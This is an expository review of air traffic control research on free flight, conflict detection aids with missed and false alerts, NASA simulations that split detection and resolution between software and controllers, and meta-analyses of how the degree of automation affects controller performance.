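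Crews in the early trials did not know other pilots' intentions, so when an aircraft turned or levelled off, they sometimes got a conflict alert at short notice and radioed each other to ask what was happening. Hoekstra's team responded by marking on the display the directions, speeds and climb rates that would cause a conflict within five minutes, and proposed a rule against choosing them. The rule removes much of the uncertainty by taking away some of the pilots' freedom. For example, a pilot climbing towards another aircraft's altitude could not rely on levelling off in time, and would have to climb more slowly or change course.

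This evidence comes from the system's designers, and trials with working equipment cannot establish how safe the system would be when equipment failed. Each manoeuvre is calculated as if the other aircraft will not move, which protects against one crew not responding. This offers less protection if an aircraft broadcasts the wrong position, because its own software and that of every other aircraft may then use the same wrong position.

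Still, Metzger and Parasuraman's results are evidence only against intermediate arrangements, where pilots separate themselves and an unaided controller is supposed to catch their failures. Hoekstra's complete design has no monitoring controller who could be late. But Hoekstra expected a series of transitional stages before pilots took over completely, and controllers could end up in that unaided monitoring role during those stages.

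The recommendation to keep authority with controllers also goes a little beyond the experiment's results. The active controllers were allowed to issue clearances and did so to resolve conflicts, while the monitors were not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having authority from the effect of using it. A controller who has full authority but almost never needs to use it might give warnings as late as the monitors did. The results support having controllers resolve conflicts routinely more than they support having them intervene only as a last resort.

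## Conflict detection aids and what happened when they erred, after 2001

In the 2001 experiment, the monitors who reported conflicts late had no software to help them. A conflict detection aid, which predicts conflicts and alerts the controller, was an obvious remedy to try because a computer can project the tracks of 17 aircraft forward and compare all 136 pairs.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two conflict detection aids in US en-route centers. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's path in a straight line from its current speed and heading, and predicts losses of separation two to three minutes ahead. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and cleared route changes, and can predict losses of separation up to 20 minutes ahead.

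A short-range alert would not have helped much when monitoring controllers detected conflicts late. In heavy traffic they gave less than about 165 seconds of warning on average, which is within the range of Conflict Alert. Recovering the lost two minutes would take a tool more like the probe. But the probe can predict conflicts further ahead partly because it uses aircraft's planned routes. Under free flight, pilots could change those routes, and the software would then lack the same information as the controller.

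### A reliable aid and an inaccurate one

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested a conflict aid in two experiments with experienced controllers in simulated free flight. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it than without it. The lower workload fits the suggestion from the 2001 experiment that searching for conflicts is itself hard work, since the aid took over part of the search.

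In the second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it than with it. This is surprising because aircraft stay on the radar display even when the aid fails to flag a conflict, so a controller who searched just as carefully with the aid as without it should have done equally well. Having the aid must therefore have changed how the controllers worked.

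A result about one conflict is weak evidence, since each controller either detects it or doesn't. Experimenters can't easily get more data by repeating the failure, because controllers who have caught the aid's error will probably watch it more closely afterwards. The experiments also don't show whether an aid closes the gap between monitoring and active control. To find out, researchers would have to test both roles with and without the aid and see whether it helped monitors more.

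### Overreliance and where controllers look

When a controller misses a conflict that the aid also missed, the usual explanation is overreliance, which means checking an aid's work less than its error rate warrants. Some reduction in checking is sensible, because a controller who re-examines every pair of aircraft the software has examined gains little from it and has less time for other work. Missing the same conflict as the aid is therefore not proof of overreliance.

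Gaze data can narrow down why a controller with an aid failed to report two converging aircraft. If the controller hardly looked at either aircraft in the preceding minutes, and other controllers often looked at the same pair when they had no aid, the aid probably drew attention away. If the controller looked back and forth between the two aircraft and still said nothing, either the problem was judgement or the controller suspected a conflict and was waiting for the software to confirm it. Hunter and Parush found in 2009 that long looks at a converging pair, and frequent glances between the aircraft and the point where they would meet, preceded successful detection, while scattered looking preceded failures. But their displays showed a single converging pair, and a controller with 17 aircraft on the screen has good reason to look around.

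The position of the alert on the screen may also affect where controllers look. Parasuraman and Metzger (2005), in *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, expected that in heavy traffic, exchanging text messages with pilots by datalink would make controllers look away from the radar. They put the conflict information on the radar display and compared a simple visual cue, a more detailed visual cue, and a visual cue with sound. They expected the sound to bring earlier detection because controllers can hear it while looking elsewhere.

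In results published in 2006, cueing improved detection, but adding sound to the visual cues did not improve it further or guide the controllers' eyes any better. The visual cues may already have been hard to miss. If so, the controllers' remaining difficulties, which were worse in heavy traffic, arose after they had noticed the cue.

Evidence from live operations suggests another way an aid can draw attention from the radar. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why aircraft had lost separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 although the automated detection tool was working as designed. They suggested that examining the conflicts a tool presents leaves controllers less time to look for conflicts themselves. This problem is nearly the opposite of overreliance, because a conscientious controller who checks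 every alert could miss an unflagged conflict. Telling that controller to trust the tool less would make things worse.

### Paper strips, electronic strips and a conflict probe

Busy en-route sectors often have two controllers. The radar controller watches the traffic and talks to pilots, while the data controller handles flight plans, looks further ahead and helps with the radar when needed. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) had sixteen controllers take turns in the two positions, in light and heavy traffic. The controllers used paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a conflict probe that also let them try out a clearance before issuing it.

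The report's abstract states that more automation lowered situation awareness, but its executive summary gives more mixed results. Awareness was lower with the electronic strips than with either paper or the full probe, yet the objective measures, and the controllers' ratings of their awareness of potential separation losses, were lower with full automation and in heavy traffic. Willems and Heiney used several measures of awareness, including SAGAT and a new tool of their own, and these evidently did not all change in the same way. The study supports the claim that automation can lower awareness, but not that awareness falls steadily with each added step of automation.

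More automation also raised workload in Willems and Heiney's study, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman's reliable aid lowered it. Willems and Heiney's controllers had never used the tool, which gave them lists to read and plans to test as well as alerts. Some of the extra workload might disappear with practice.

Controllers had lower awareness and higher workload with more automation, but wherever the expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated controllers better with more automation. Controllers also trusted the automation more when they had more of it, and less when traffic was heavy. An aid can apparently improve controllers' performance while leaving them less well informed, at least as long as it keeps working.

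The eye movements suggest a possible cause of the loss. With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar display and more at the tool, though heavy traffic drew their attention back to the radar. Willems and Heiney concluded that the automation more than made up for the data controller's reduced help with the radar in light traffic, but not in heavy traffic. A radar controller can therefore lose help watching the radar because the data controller is using an aid. An experiment with one controller per sector would not show this effect.

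Planning also suffered in heavy traffic. With the full probe, controllers spent much longer talking to the next sector when traffic was light than when it was heavy. One explanation Willems and Heiney offer is that controllers had time in light traffic to work out detailed solutions and discuss them, while in heavy traffic the radar controller needed the data controller's help with immediate tasks. The probe's main advantage is that it detects conflicts well in advance, but controllers had less time to use it in heavy traffic, when there were more conflicts to plan for.

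### Missed alerts and false alerts

An aid, like a controller, can miss a conflict or raise a false alarm. Researchers distinguish between reliance, leaving traffic unchecked when there is no alert, and compliance, acting when there is one. A missed alert does harm through reliance, because the controller assumes there is no conflict. False alerts take time to check, and after enough of them compliance may fall, with the controller responding slowly or not at all.

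Controllers also learn different lessons from misses and false alerts. After catching the aid missing a conflict, a controller will probably search the radar more carefully, which is good protection against the next miss. But a controller who has just dismissed several false alerts is more likely to dismiss the next alert, which may be real.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared the effects of misses and false alerts. Some aircraft in their simulation manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one. Their performance was significantly worse with an imperfect aid, and misses did more harm than false alerts, though this trend was marginal. The controllers also felt more confident of managing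 without the automation when it was imperfect.

Rein and colleagues later compared aided and unaided performance in Rovira and Parasuraman's 2010 paper on the same question. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate, and positive values mean performance was better with the aid.

| Type of aid | Conflicts flagged | Alerts that were correct | Effect compared with no aid |
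|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to misses | 67% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Prone to false alerts | 100% | 75% | 0.49 |

Only the larger effect was statistically significant. On average, certified controllers did no worse with either imperfect aid than with no aid, so the harm Rovira and Parasuraman reported in 2007 was probably measured against the reliable aid. The aid that missed conflicts also made more errors overall, so the kind of error may not explain the whole difference between the two imperfect aids.

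An average effect near zero could also mean that controllers did better on the two-thirds of conflicts that the aid flagged and worse on the third that it did not. Metzger and Parasuraman's result for a single conflict makes this quite plausible.

Other tasks have given the opposite ranking. Rein and colleagues include a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, in which students did a simulated flying task with one of two aids, each correct 60% of the time. The aid that flagged every real event but also gave many false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The aid that flagged only 20% of events, with no false alarms, lowered one measure by about one standard deviation and did not lower the other. The measured tasks were not the students' main task. False alarms may do more damage when they interrupt someone busy with something else than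 when checking them means looking at traffic the controller is already watching.

### How reliable an aid needs to be

Because conflicts are rare, even an accurate aid can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 2,000 pairs of aircraft come fairly close to each other and 20 of them would lose separation if nobody acted. An aid that flags 95% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs would give 19 true alerts and 99 false ones, so only 16% of its alerts would be correct. Designers can reduce false alerts by requiring stronger evidence before an alert, but then the true alerts come later and a few may not come at all.

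The same figures show why people can disagree about whether an aid is reliable. A common definition is:

reliability = correct responses ÷ all responses

The aid's reliability is 1,900 ÷ 2,000 = 95% if the calculation includes the 1,881 pairs for which it correctly gave no alert, but 19 ÷ 119 = 16% if it includes only alerts and missed conflicts. An engineer can therefore call the aid excellent while the controllers who use it complain that it is nearly always wrong.

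Rein and colleagues tried to establish how reliable an aid must be to help. They pooled 34 comparisons of aided and unaided performance from 12 studies, with tasks ranging from baggage screening to air traffic control. Performance tended to improve when the aid was more than about 65% reliable. The 95% confidence interval for this threshold ran from 39% to 72%.

They then applied the standard to Conflict Probe, using an engineering study that had created conflicts by shifting the timing of recorded flights at the Washington center. The study covered about 17,000 encounters in which two aircraft came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. The probe missed almost no conflicts outright, so the engineers counted late alerts as misses. The probe's reliability was above the interval with generous credit for correctly not alerting, and below it with no such credit.

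The 65% threshold is uncertain. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, both came from the same research group, and without them there would be no threshold to estimate. The analysis also included only studies whose participants had seen the aid make errors or knew that it could, so it is a poor guide to the first failure of an aid that had always worked before.

Four years later, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) tried to find the minimum reliability by experiment in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*. Eight controllers each worked 12 sessions in a busy sector. The researchers planned to vary the probe's alert settings, but a technical problem kept them the same throughout, and the controllers used a less reliable probe in more runs than intended. The study therefore could not find the minimum.

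The controllers used the probe only when it appeared on the radar display, where it improved their performance even at low reliability. With the older algorithm, they found the many yellow alerts a nuisance and a distraction. Yellow alerts are less serious than red ones, which mark a predicted loss of separation. Willems and colleagues recommended showing only red alerts on the radar display, though the controllers still wanted some information about near misses. Eight controllers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that controllers will tolerate a fair number of false alerts from an aid placed where they are already looking.

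### Better detection overall, worse detection by the controller

An aid can make controllers worse at finding conflicts themselves and still leave far fewer conflicts undetected. Suppose controllers without an aid detect 80% of conflicts in time. They then get an aid that flags 95% of conflicts, and they act on every alert. Because they now search less, they find only half of the conflicts that the aid misses. If a is the share the aid flags and h is the share of the remainder that the controller finds, then:

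overall detection = a + (1 − a) × h = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%

The table shows what happens to 1,000 conflicts for different values of h.

| | No aid | Aid, controller finds 80% of the rest | Aid, controller finds 50% of the rest | Aid, controller finds none of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the aid | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Found by the controller alone | 800 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Missed by both | 200 | 10 | 25 | 50 |

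With the aid, undetected conflicts fall from 200 to 25, although the controller's own detection rate drops from 80% to 50%. If that rate had stayed at 80%, only 10 would have gone undetected. An experiment that tests only the conflicts the aid misses will therefore show harm, even though the aid greatly reduces the total number undetected. Metzger and Parasuraman's finding concerns one such conflict, so it does not show that controllers would be safer without an aid.

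The benefit depends on how good the aid is. If it flagged only 60% of conflicts and the controller found half of the rest, overall detection would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, the same as with no aid. Rovira and Parasuraman's miss-prone aid, which flagged 67% of conflicts and made almost no difference on average, may have been close to this break-even point.

Overreliance may not explain the whole drop from 80% to 50%. The conflicts that software misses may also be unusually hard for people to detect, for instance because a pilot turns without warning, and controllers might find only 60% of them even without an aid. The main strength of Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment is that it avoids this problem by comparing the same conflict with and without the aid.

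The example assumes that the controller acts on every true alert. If the controller has learned from false alerts to dismiss one true alert in ten, another 95 conflicts go unresolved, and the total rises from 25 to 120. Ignored alerts would then add six times as many unresolved conflicts as reduced searching. Failing to notice an alert has the same effect as dismissing it. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, used eye tracking to study unnoticed alerts because displays in digital control towers are becoming crowded enough to make warnings hard to spot.

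During an outage, the controller must detect every conflict unaided. If the controller continued to find only half of them, 500 in every 1,000 would go undetected, compared with 200 for a controller who had never had the aid. If the aid were out of service for 1% of conflicts, the overall number missed would rise only from 25 to about 30 per 1,000, but the extra misses would all come during the outage, possibly within a few minutes in one sector. An average taken while the aid is working does not measure how well controllers detect conflicts during an outage, which is called their return-to-manual performance.

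## NASA experiments that divided detection, resolution and routine tasks, 2010 to 2018

In early 2010, NASA's Ames Research Center simulated a control room in which software searched for all the conflicts and resolved most of them, while controllers handled those it passed to them. *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints* (Prevot, Homola and colleagues, 2011) describes four three-hour runs with about twice the usual traffic. One sector, normally limited to 18 aircraft, at times held 62. Aircraft lost separation 42 times, compared with 1,450 times in the traffic scripts if nobody had acted. In 64% of the 42 losses, the software had detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all. Controllers' workload depended more on storms and arrival schedules than on the number of aircraft, and after the quietest phases they called the work "dull and boring".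 The simulation had no condition in which controllers searched for conflicts themselves, so it could not measure what they lost by leaving the search to software.

The same laboratory later ran three part-task simulations, in which software did some of the controller's tasks and researchers measured how well the controller did one of the others. The first, in March 2015, tested conflict detection. The second, in May, tested conflict resolution, and the last tested delivering arrivals on schedule. Each used eight retired en-route controllers, all of whom worked in every condition. Metzger and Parasuraman had stopped controllers from issuing clearances and found that the controllers reported conflicts later in heavy traffic. The NASA simulations could test whether taking away a different task affected performance differently.

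### Resolving conflicts that software found

In the May study, each controller worked a single high-altitude sector, which held up to 18 aircraft in normal traffic and 22 in heavier traffic. In one condition, the controller searched the radar display for conflicts and issued clearances to resolve them. In the other, software searched for conflicts, and the researchers kept the display blank until it predicted one so that controllers could not search too. All the traffic then appeared, with the two aircraft in conflict highlighted, and disappeared when the software no longer predicted a conflict.

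These controllers had full authority over traffic they could see only some of the time, which is nearly the reverse of passive monitoring.

In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues measured the time from detection to the clearance that resolved the conflict. If software detected the conflict, timing usually started when the traffic appeared. If controllers detected it, timing started when they typed a command to mark the pair of aircraft.

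| Clearances issued within 30 seconds of detection | Software detected | Controller detected |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 49% | 59% |
| Normal traffic | 46% | 56% |
| Heavier traffic | 51% | 64% |
| Both aircraft level | 52% | 61% |
| One or both climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

Controllers more often responded quickly to conflicts they had found themselves, and the difference was largest in heavier traffic. A plausible reason is that a controller who has found a conflict has already compared the two aircraft's altitudes and tracks, and probably knows what is flying nearby. A controller who has just been alerted to one has to learn all of this before choosing a safe clearance. Mercer and colleagues concluded that taking part in detection helps a controller resolve the conflict.

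The researchers also gave the controllers no tool for checking a planned clearance against the surrounding traffic, because they did not want the results to depend on particular software. With such a tool, controllers in a real control room might recover some of the lost time.

### Planned clearances and immediate fixes

Controllers also seemed to resolve conflicts earlier when software found them. They issued most clearances soon after the traffic appeared and very few in the last 200 seconds before the predicted loss of separation. When they searched for conflicts themselves, they issued many clearances in those last 200 seconds.

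Screen recordings suggested that the later clearances were often deliberate. Controllers fitted each one into a larger plan, and sometimes delayed it so that a series of manoeuvres would work better. With the blank screen, they tended to "see and fix", learning perhaps just enough about the traffic to resolve the conflict safely. Mercer and colleagues link this change to what Dekker and Woods call the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the job.

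These controllers did not act dangerously late when they left detection to the software, and they usually acted with more time left than when they searched for conflicts themselves. But they may have resolved the conflicts less efficiently. Claudatos describes a 2008 NASA simulation in which retired controllers with time to spare delayed aircraft less than automatic resolutions did. Mercer and colleagues, however, did not compare the delays or extra distance caused by quick and planned resolutions, so their evidence that planned resolutions were better is only indirect.

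The blank screen probably encouraged controllers to choose resolutions that needed only one instruction. If a controller turned an aircraft to avoid a conflict, the software would then predict no conflict and the display would go blank while the aircraft was still off its route. To see when to turn it back, the controller had to switch the display on by hand, which some found cumbersome. An altitude change needs no second instruction, so it was easier. At least some of the change in strategy may therefore have come from hiding the traffic, and would not happen with a detection aid on an ordinary display.

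### A difference that faded in longer runs

Mercer and colleagues acknowledge that the two response times were not quite comparable. Controllers normally keep moving the data blocks so they don't overlap, but they could not do this while the screen was blank. When the traffic reappeared, they sometimes had to move overlapping blocks apart before they could read them, which would have made them look slower at resolving conflicts that software had found.

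The typed command could make controllers look faster at resolving conflicts they had found themselves, because timing started when they typed it rather than when they noticed the conflict. If a controller notices a conflict, types the command 20 seconds later and issues a clearance 15 seconds after that, the response has taken 35 seconds, but the recorded time is only 15 seconds. Both problems favour the condition in which controllers searched for conflicts, so the true difference may be smaller than ten percentage points.

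A third problem could affect either condition. Controllers need a neighbouring sector's permission to turn an aircraft that is still in that sector, so they sometimes waited for it to arrive. If the software detected more conflicts before the aircraft had entered the controller's sector, the measured times would have included more of these waits.

The advantage of detecting one's own conflicts largely disappeared in a follow-up analysis. The original percentages combined runs of 20 and 60 minutes. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, covered only the 60-minute runs. In those runs, controllers issued a clearance within 30 seconds in 51% of cases when software detected the conflict and 53% when they detected it themselves. A difference remained in heavier traffic (49% and 59%) but not in normal traffic (52% and 51%).

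Average response times tended in the opposite direction. In the 60-minute runs, controllers took an average of 45 seconds when software detected the conflict and 68 seconds when they detected it themselves, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .088). Across all runs, the averages were about 47 and 53 seconds. If short and long runs count equally in those combined figures, the short-run average for conflicts that controllers detected was 38 seconds (2 × 53.1 − 68.1).

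| Average response time | Software detected | Controller detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20-minute runs (calculated) | 49 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 60-minute runs (published) | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |

On this calculation, run length made little difference when software did the searching, but controllers who searched for themselves took much longer in the long runs. Mercer and colleagues suggest that an hour of searching and resolving was tiring, and that controllers were fresher and more engaged in the short runs. A few long, deliberate waits could also have raised the average considerably, even if most responses were quick. In the heavier long runs, the eight controllers' averages had a mean of 66 seconds and a standard deviation of 56, so one or two people who often waited may account for much of the difference.

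The study therefore somewhat supports the idea that finding a conflict gives a controller a head start on resolving it, at least in short sessions. It doesn't show that controllers resolve conflicts faster overall when they do the searching. Response time is also a poor measure of how well someone resolves conflicts, because a controller who takes a long time could be confused or could have a plan.

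### Awareness with the traffic hidden

The researchers also asked controllers SPAM questions during the runs. In the 60-minute runs, controllers answered about 72% correctly when software searched for conflicts and 76% when they searched themselves, which was not a reliable difference. They took about a second longer to answer when software searched (7.1 seconds against 6.1). This difference was statistically significant, but Mercer and colleagues thought it too small to matter much in practice.

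Hiding the traffic did surprisingly little harm. The questions came every three minutes, so some presumably arrived while the screen was blank and controllers had to answer from memory or guess. But all the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing alone would score about 50%, which makes a loss of awareness harder to detect.

In normal traffic, when software searched for conflicts, longer response times tended to go with more accurate answers, perhaps because the traffic stayed on the screen until the controller had resolved the conflict, so a slower response gave more time to view it. When controllers searched themselves, longer response times tended to go with less accurate answers. Neither correlation was statistically significant (p = .07 for both), and the researchers tested several others, so these patterns may well be due to chance.

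Controllers rated their workload much lower when software searched for conflicts. In heavier traffic, their ratings averaged 2.1 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.1 when they searched themselves. A real detection aid would probably reduce their workload less, because they would still have a display full of traffic to monitor.

### Searching with and without handoffs

In the March study, controllers had to find conflicts but not resolve them. They were passive monitors in every condition, but the amount of other work they had varied. In some runs they did the routine tasks, which were handoffs and the accompanying radio calls. In others, software did all of these tasks by datalink.

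Claudatos compared these two arrangements in 60-minute runs with normal and heavier traffic. Controllers could mark a pair of aircraft as a possible conflict or as a definite one, and Claudatos counted whichever mark came first. Claudatos scored misses as zero, so the last row of the table divides each average by the share of conflicts detected to exclude them. For example, 304 ÷ 0.89 is about 342 seconds.

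| | Normal traffic, manual routine tasks | Normal traffic, automated routine tasks | Heavier traffic, manual routine tasks | Heavier traffic, automated routine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (1 to 6) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Conflicts missed | 5% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Average notification time, misses counted as 0 | 247 s | 259 s | 304 s | 286 s |
| Approximate average for detected conflicts | 260 s | 267 s | 342 s | 298 s |

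Automating the routine tasks seemed to lower workload a little, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .07). It had no reliable effect on notification time. The clearest benefit was in heavier traffic, where controllers missed 4% of conflicts instead of 11%. With eight controllers and about eleven conflicts in each run, that is roughly four misses instead of ten, so it is not strong evidence. The result does agree with a 2007 experiment by Kaber and colleagues, which Claudatos describes. In that experiment, students who had no help with detection found the most conflicts when software did their handoffs.

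Edwards and colleagues analysed the same simulation and reached a conclusion much less favourable to automation. They looked only at heavier traffic and compared four sets of duties. Controllers only looked for conflicts, or also did the routine tasks, or also decided on pilots' requests and coordinated with neighbouring sectors, or did everything. They measured how long controllers took to mark a conflict after the labels of both aircraft became visible.

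Controllers were slowest when looking for conflicts was their only task, at 340 seconds on average. They were fastest, at 282 seconds, when they also did the routine tasks but made no decisions, and this was reliably faster than with any other set of duties. Adding decisions without the routine tasks gave no reliable improvement over looking for conflicts alone.

So a monitor's speed may depend on which duties remain as well as how many. A handoff makes the controller look at each aircraft as it enters the sector, and the pilot's first call draws attention to it again. Over an hour, the controller attends to all the traffic this way, one aircraft at a time. Pil1ot requests draw attention only to the aircraft that need something. The SPAM results fit this explanation, since controllers answered questions about the traffic faster in both conditions that included routine tasks.

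The two analyses apparently share some runs, so they are not independent. Their results differ less than they seem to, because Edwards and colleagues timed only the conflicts that controllers detected, while Claudatos's averages included the misses as zeros. In heavier traffic, controllers doing the routine tasks by hand gave only 18 seconds more warning by Claudatos's measure. Without the zeros, the difference is about 44 seconds, closer to the 58 seconds Edwards and colleagues found.

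In heavier traffic, controllers who did the handoffs themselves seem to have found most conflicts earlier but missed more of them. They may have missed mainly the conflicts they would otherwise have reported late, which would make their average look better than it should. Even if the 44-second advantage is real, it matters less than the extra misses, because controllers in both arrangements gave about five minutes' warning or more on average for the conflicts they detected, and none for those they missed. On these figures, a designer who cared mainly about safety in heavy traffic would automate the handoffs and find another way to keep the controller familiar with each aircraft.

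### Late reports in lighter traffic

Controllers gave less warning in normal traffic than in heavier traffic, the opposite of what the 2001 experiments by Metzger and Parasuraman and by Galster, Duley and colleagues suggest. Claudatos wrote in the abstract that detection was slowest in normal traffic with automated routine tasks. But the averages in the thesis show the least warning in normal traffic with manual tasks, and the 12-second difference between these two conditions could easily be chance (p = .58). The result to explain is therefore the slow detection in normal traffic, whether or not routine tasks were automated.

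Edwards and colleagues offered underload, which means having too little to do to stay alert, as a possible explanation for why controllers were slowest when they only looked for conflicts, even in heavier traffic. In that condition, the slowest detections came from controllers who reported low workload and took a long time to answer the SPAM questions. However, this analysis divided eight people into up to four groups, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

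The controllers missed fewer conflicts in lighter traffic, although having too little to do should have made them miss more. They also rated their workload at about 3 out of 6, which does not suggest that they were idle. The results fit better with controllers waiting for a conflict to become certain, which would delay their reports without causing misses. Claudatos suggests that controllers with attention to spare kept watching a suspicious pair of aircraft and marked it when they would normally have issued a clearance.

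This explanation also has a problem, because the controllers had a separate "possible" command for pairs they were unsure about. If they had used it as instructed, waiting for certainty would not have delayed the first mark. Claudatos thinks they may have ignored the instruction out of professional habit. Counting how often they used the command in lighter and heavier traffic would be a simple check.

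The traffic itself may also have contributed. Normal runs had about nine conflicts and heavier runs about eleven, so the two sets were not identical, and the conflicts in heavier traffic may have been visible sooner. Metzger and Parasuraman's rotated scenarios would not have solved this, because they matched the traffic between roles but not between traffic loads.

Edwards and colleagues found slow detections when controllers only looked for conflicts, but deliberate waiting is a less convincing explanation for these. The controllers were also slower to answer questions about the traffic, which holding back a report would not cause. They probably knew the traffic less well, but they may still have missed few conflicts because they had nothing else to do and could keep searching.

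### When software took both tasks

In the last simulation in the series, Edwards, Martin and colleagues (*The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control*, 2017) asked controllers to bring arrivals for Phoenix over a fixed point within 30 seconds of their scheduled time. Controllers also detected and resolved conflicts in one condition, and software did both in another. Software handled the handoffs throughout. About 90% of arrivals were on time in both conditions, with an average error of 12 seconds when controllers handled the conflicts and 11 seconds when software did.

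Having software take over two of a controller's main tasks also made surprisingly little difference to workload. In 90-minute runs that began quiet, became busy and ended quiet, controllers rated their workload in the busy period at 3.6 out of 6 when software handled conflicts and 4.1 when they handled conflicts themselves. In runs that began and ended busy, the ratings were about the same either way.

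When controllers handled conflicts themselves, they rated the second quiet period harder than the first (3.3 against 2.8), although both had the same amount of traffic. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a quiet start can lower alertness and make everything afterwards feel more demanding. Tiredness after the busy period would also explain the ratings. If the alertness explanation is right, an experiment that measures the effects of underload only while traffic is light could miss some of them.

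The delays to arrivals may help explain why the software saved so little effort. They rose around the times of some scripted conflicts, even when the software was responsible for resolving them. Edwards and colleagues suspect that controllers neglected the arrivals to make sure the conflicts did not become losses of separation, although the traffic may also have been harder to schedule then. But the controllers were free to step in whenever they thought the software would fail, and they had to keep watching for conflicts themselves to know when to do so.

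## Whether the cost carries over to supervising automation, 2014 to 2026

Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers monitored aircraft whose pilots were responsible for staying apart, a role the two researchers treated as equivalent to supervising automation. Jara and Corker (2002) made the same comparison in *Supervisory control*, which studied the delegation of separation to pilots under the engineering term for overseeing an automated system. In both roles, someone or something else does the work and the controller has to notice when it goes wrong. If the roles are equivalent, the controllers' late reports in the 2001 experiment are a warning about any job in which software resolves conflicts while a person monitors it.

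Most of the evidence since 2014 compares people who supervise a lot of automation with people who supervise a little, and most of the participants are students. A more direct test would give the same controllers the same traffic twice, once with pilots separating themselves and once with software separating the aircraft.

### Watching pilots and supervising software

| Feature | Watching self-separating pilots, 2001 | Supervising software that resolves conflicts |
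|---|---|---|
| Known intentions | Unknown until a pilot manoeuvred | Software can display its plan in advance |
| Alerts | None | Usually present, but may fail along with the resolutions |
| Authority to intervene | None, only a button for reporting | Usually full, but seldom used |
| How often failures occur | Several conflicts to report in every run | Perhaps one in weeks of work |
| Time on task | Simulator runs | Full working turns, day after day |
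| Practice | Skilled controllers, new to monitoring | Skilled at first, but later recruits may have controlled little traffic |

The first three rows mostly favour the supervisor. If software is going to stop a climb at 25,000 feet, it can show that altitude before the climb begins. This removes the uncertainty that can delay a report about a self-separating pilot. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on displays that show what automation is doing and why. These displays tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people supervised the automation and when they responded to its proposals. But more than half of the experiments were military, and only two concerned civil aviation.

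Displaying the software's intentions helps least when the software fails to detect a conflict, which is the most important failure here. It then has no plan to display for those two aircraft. An alert based on the same prediction will also be missing, so the supervisor has to find the pair unaided, as the monitors did in 2001.

A supervisor can usually step in but may have little reason to. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* reports one example, an experiment on future operations around Munich. About 100 aircraft appeared in each 45-minute scenario, with few conflicts, and participants were told to intervene only if aircraft were in danger of losing separation. They had authority to intervene, which the 2001 monitors lacked, but would seldom have used it.

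Present-day controllers are busier than passive monitors, even with a good deal of automation. In the aviation magazine *HindSight*, Lamoureux describes how working controllers learn to include the list of system messages in their scan and to pass the mouse cursor over it. On this account, staying in control involves continuous interaction.

The roles probably differ most in how often failures occur. The 2001 monitors had to report every conflict, while a supervisor has to catch only those the software leaves unresolved. Hoekstra's figures imply roughly nine conflicts an hour among 17 aircraft. Software that resolved 99% of them would leave one unresolved every 11 hours, and at 99.9% it would leave one every 111 hours. No experimenter can keep controllers in a simulator for that long, so almost every study of supervision uses automation that fails far more often than anyone would accept in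 service.

### What more automation does in the laboratory

Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a job a machine does. They divide the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that covers later stages, or does more within a stage, has a higher degree. For example, a tool that highlights converging aircraft has a lower degree than one that also turns them.

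In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while it worked and worsen performance when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rank orders that runs from −1 to +1.

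| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the expected direction, but only the benefit to routine performance is strong. Five of the nine studies of return-to-manual performance found that people did worse after more automation, and three found no relationship. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about .06 for return-to-manual performance and about .10 for awareness. The paper reports a p-value of .056 for workload, but its t value of 1.28 across 12 studies corresponds to a one-sided p of about .11, so the workload result is weaker than reported.

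The method also discards the size of each effect. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each study and gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. A study in which people lost two seconds can therefore count as much as one in which they lost two minutes, and a study with few participants will often count as showing no effect.

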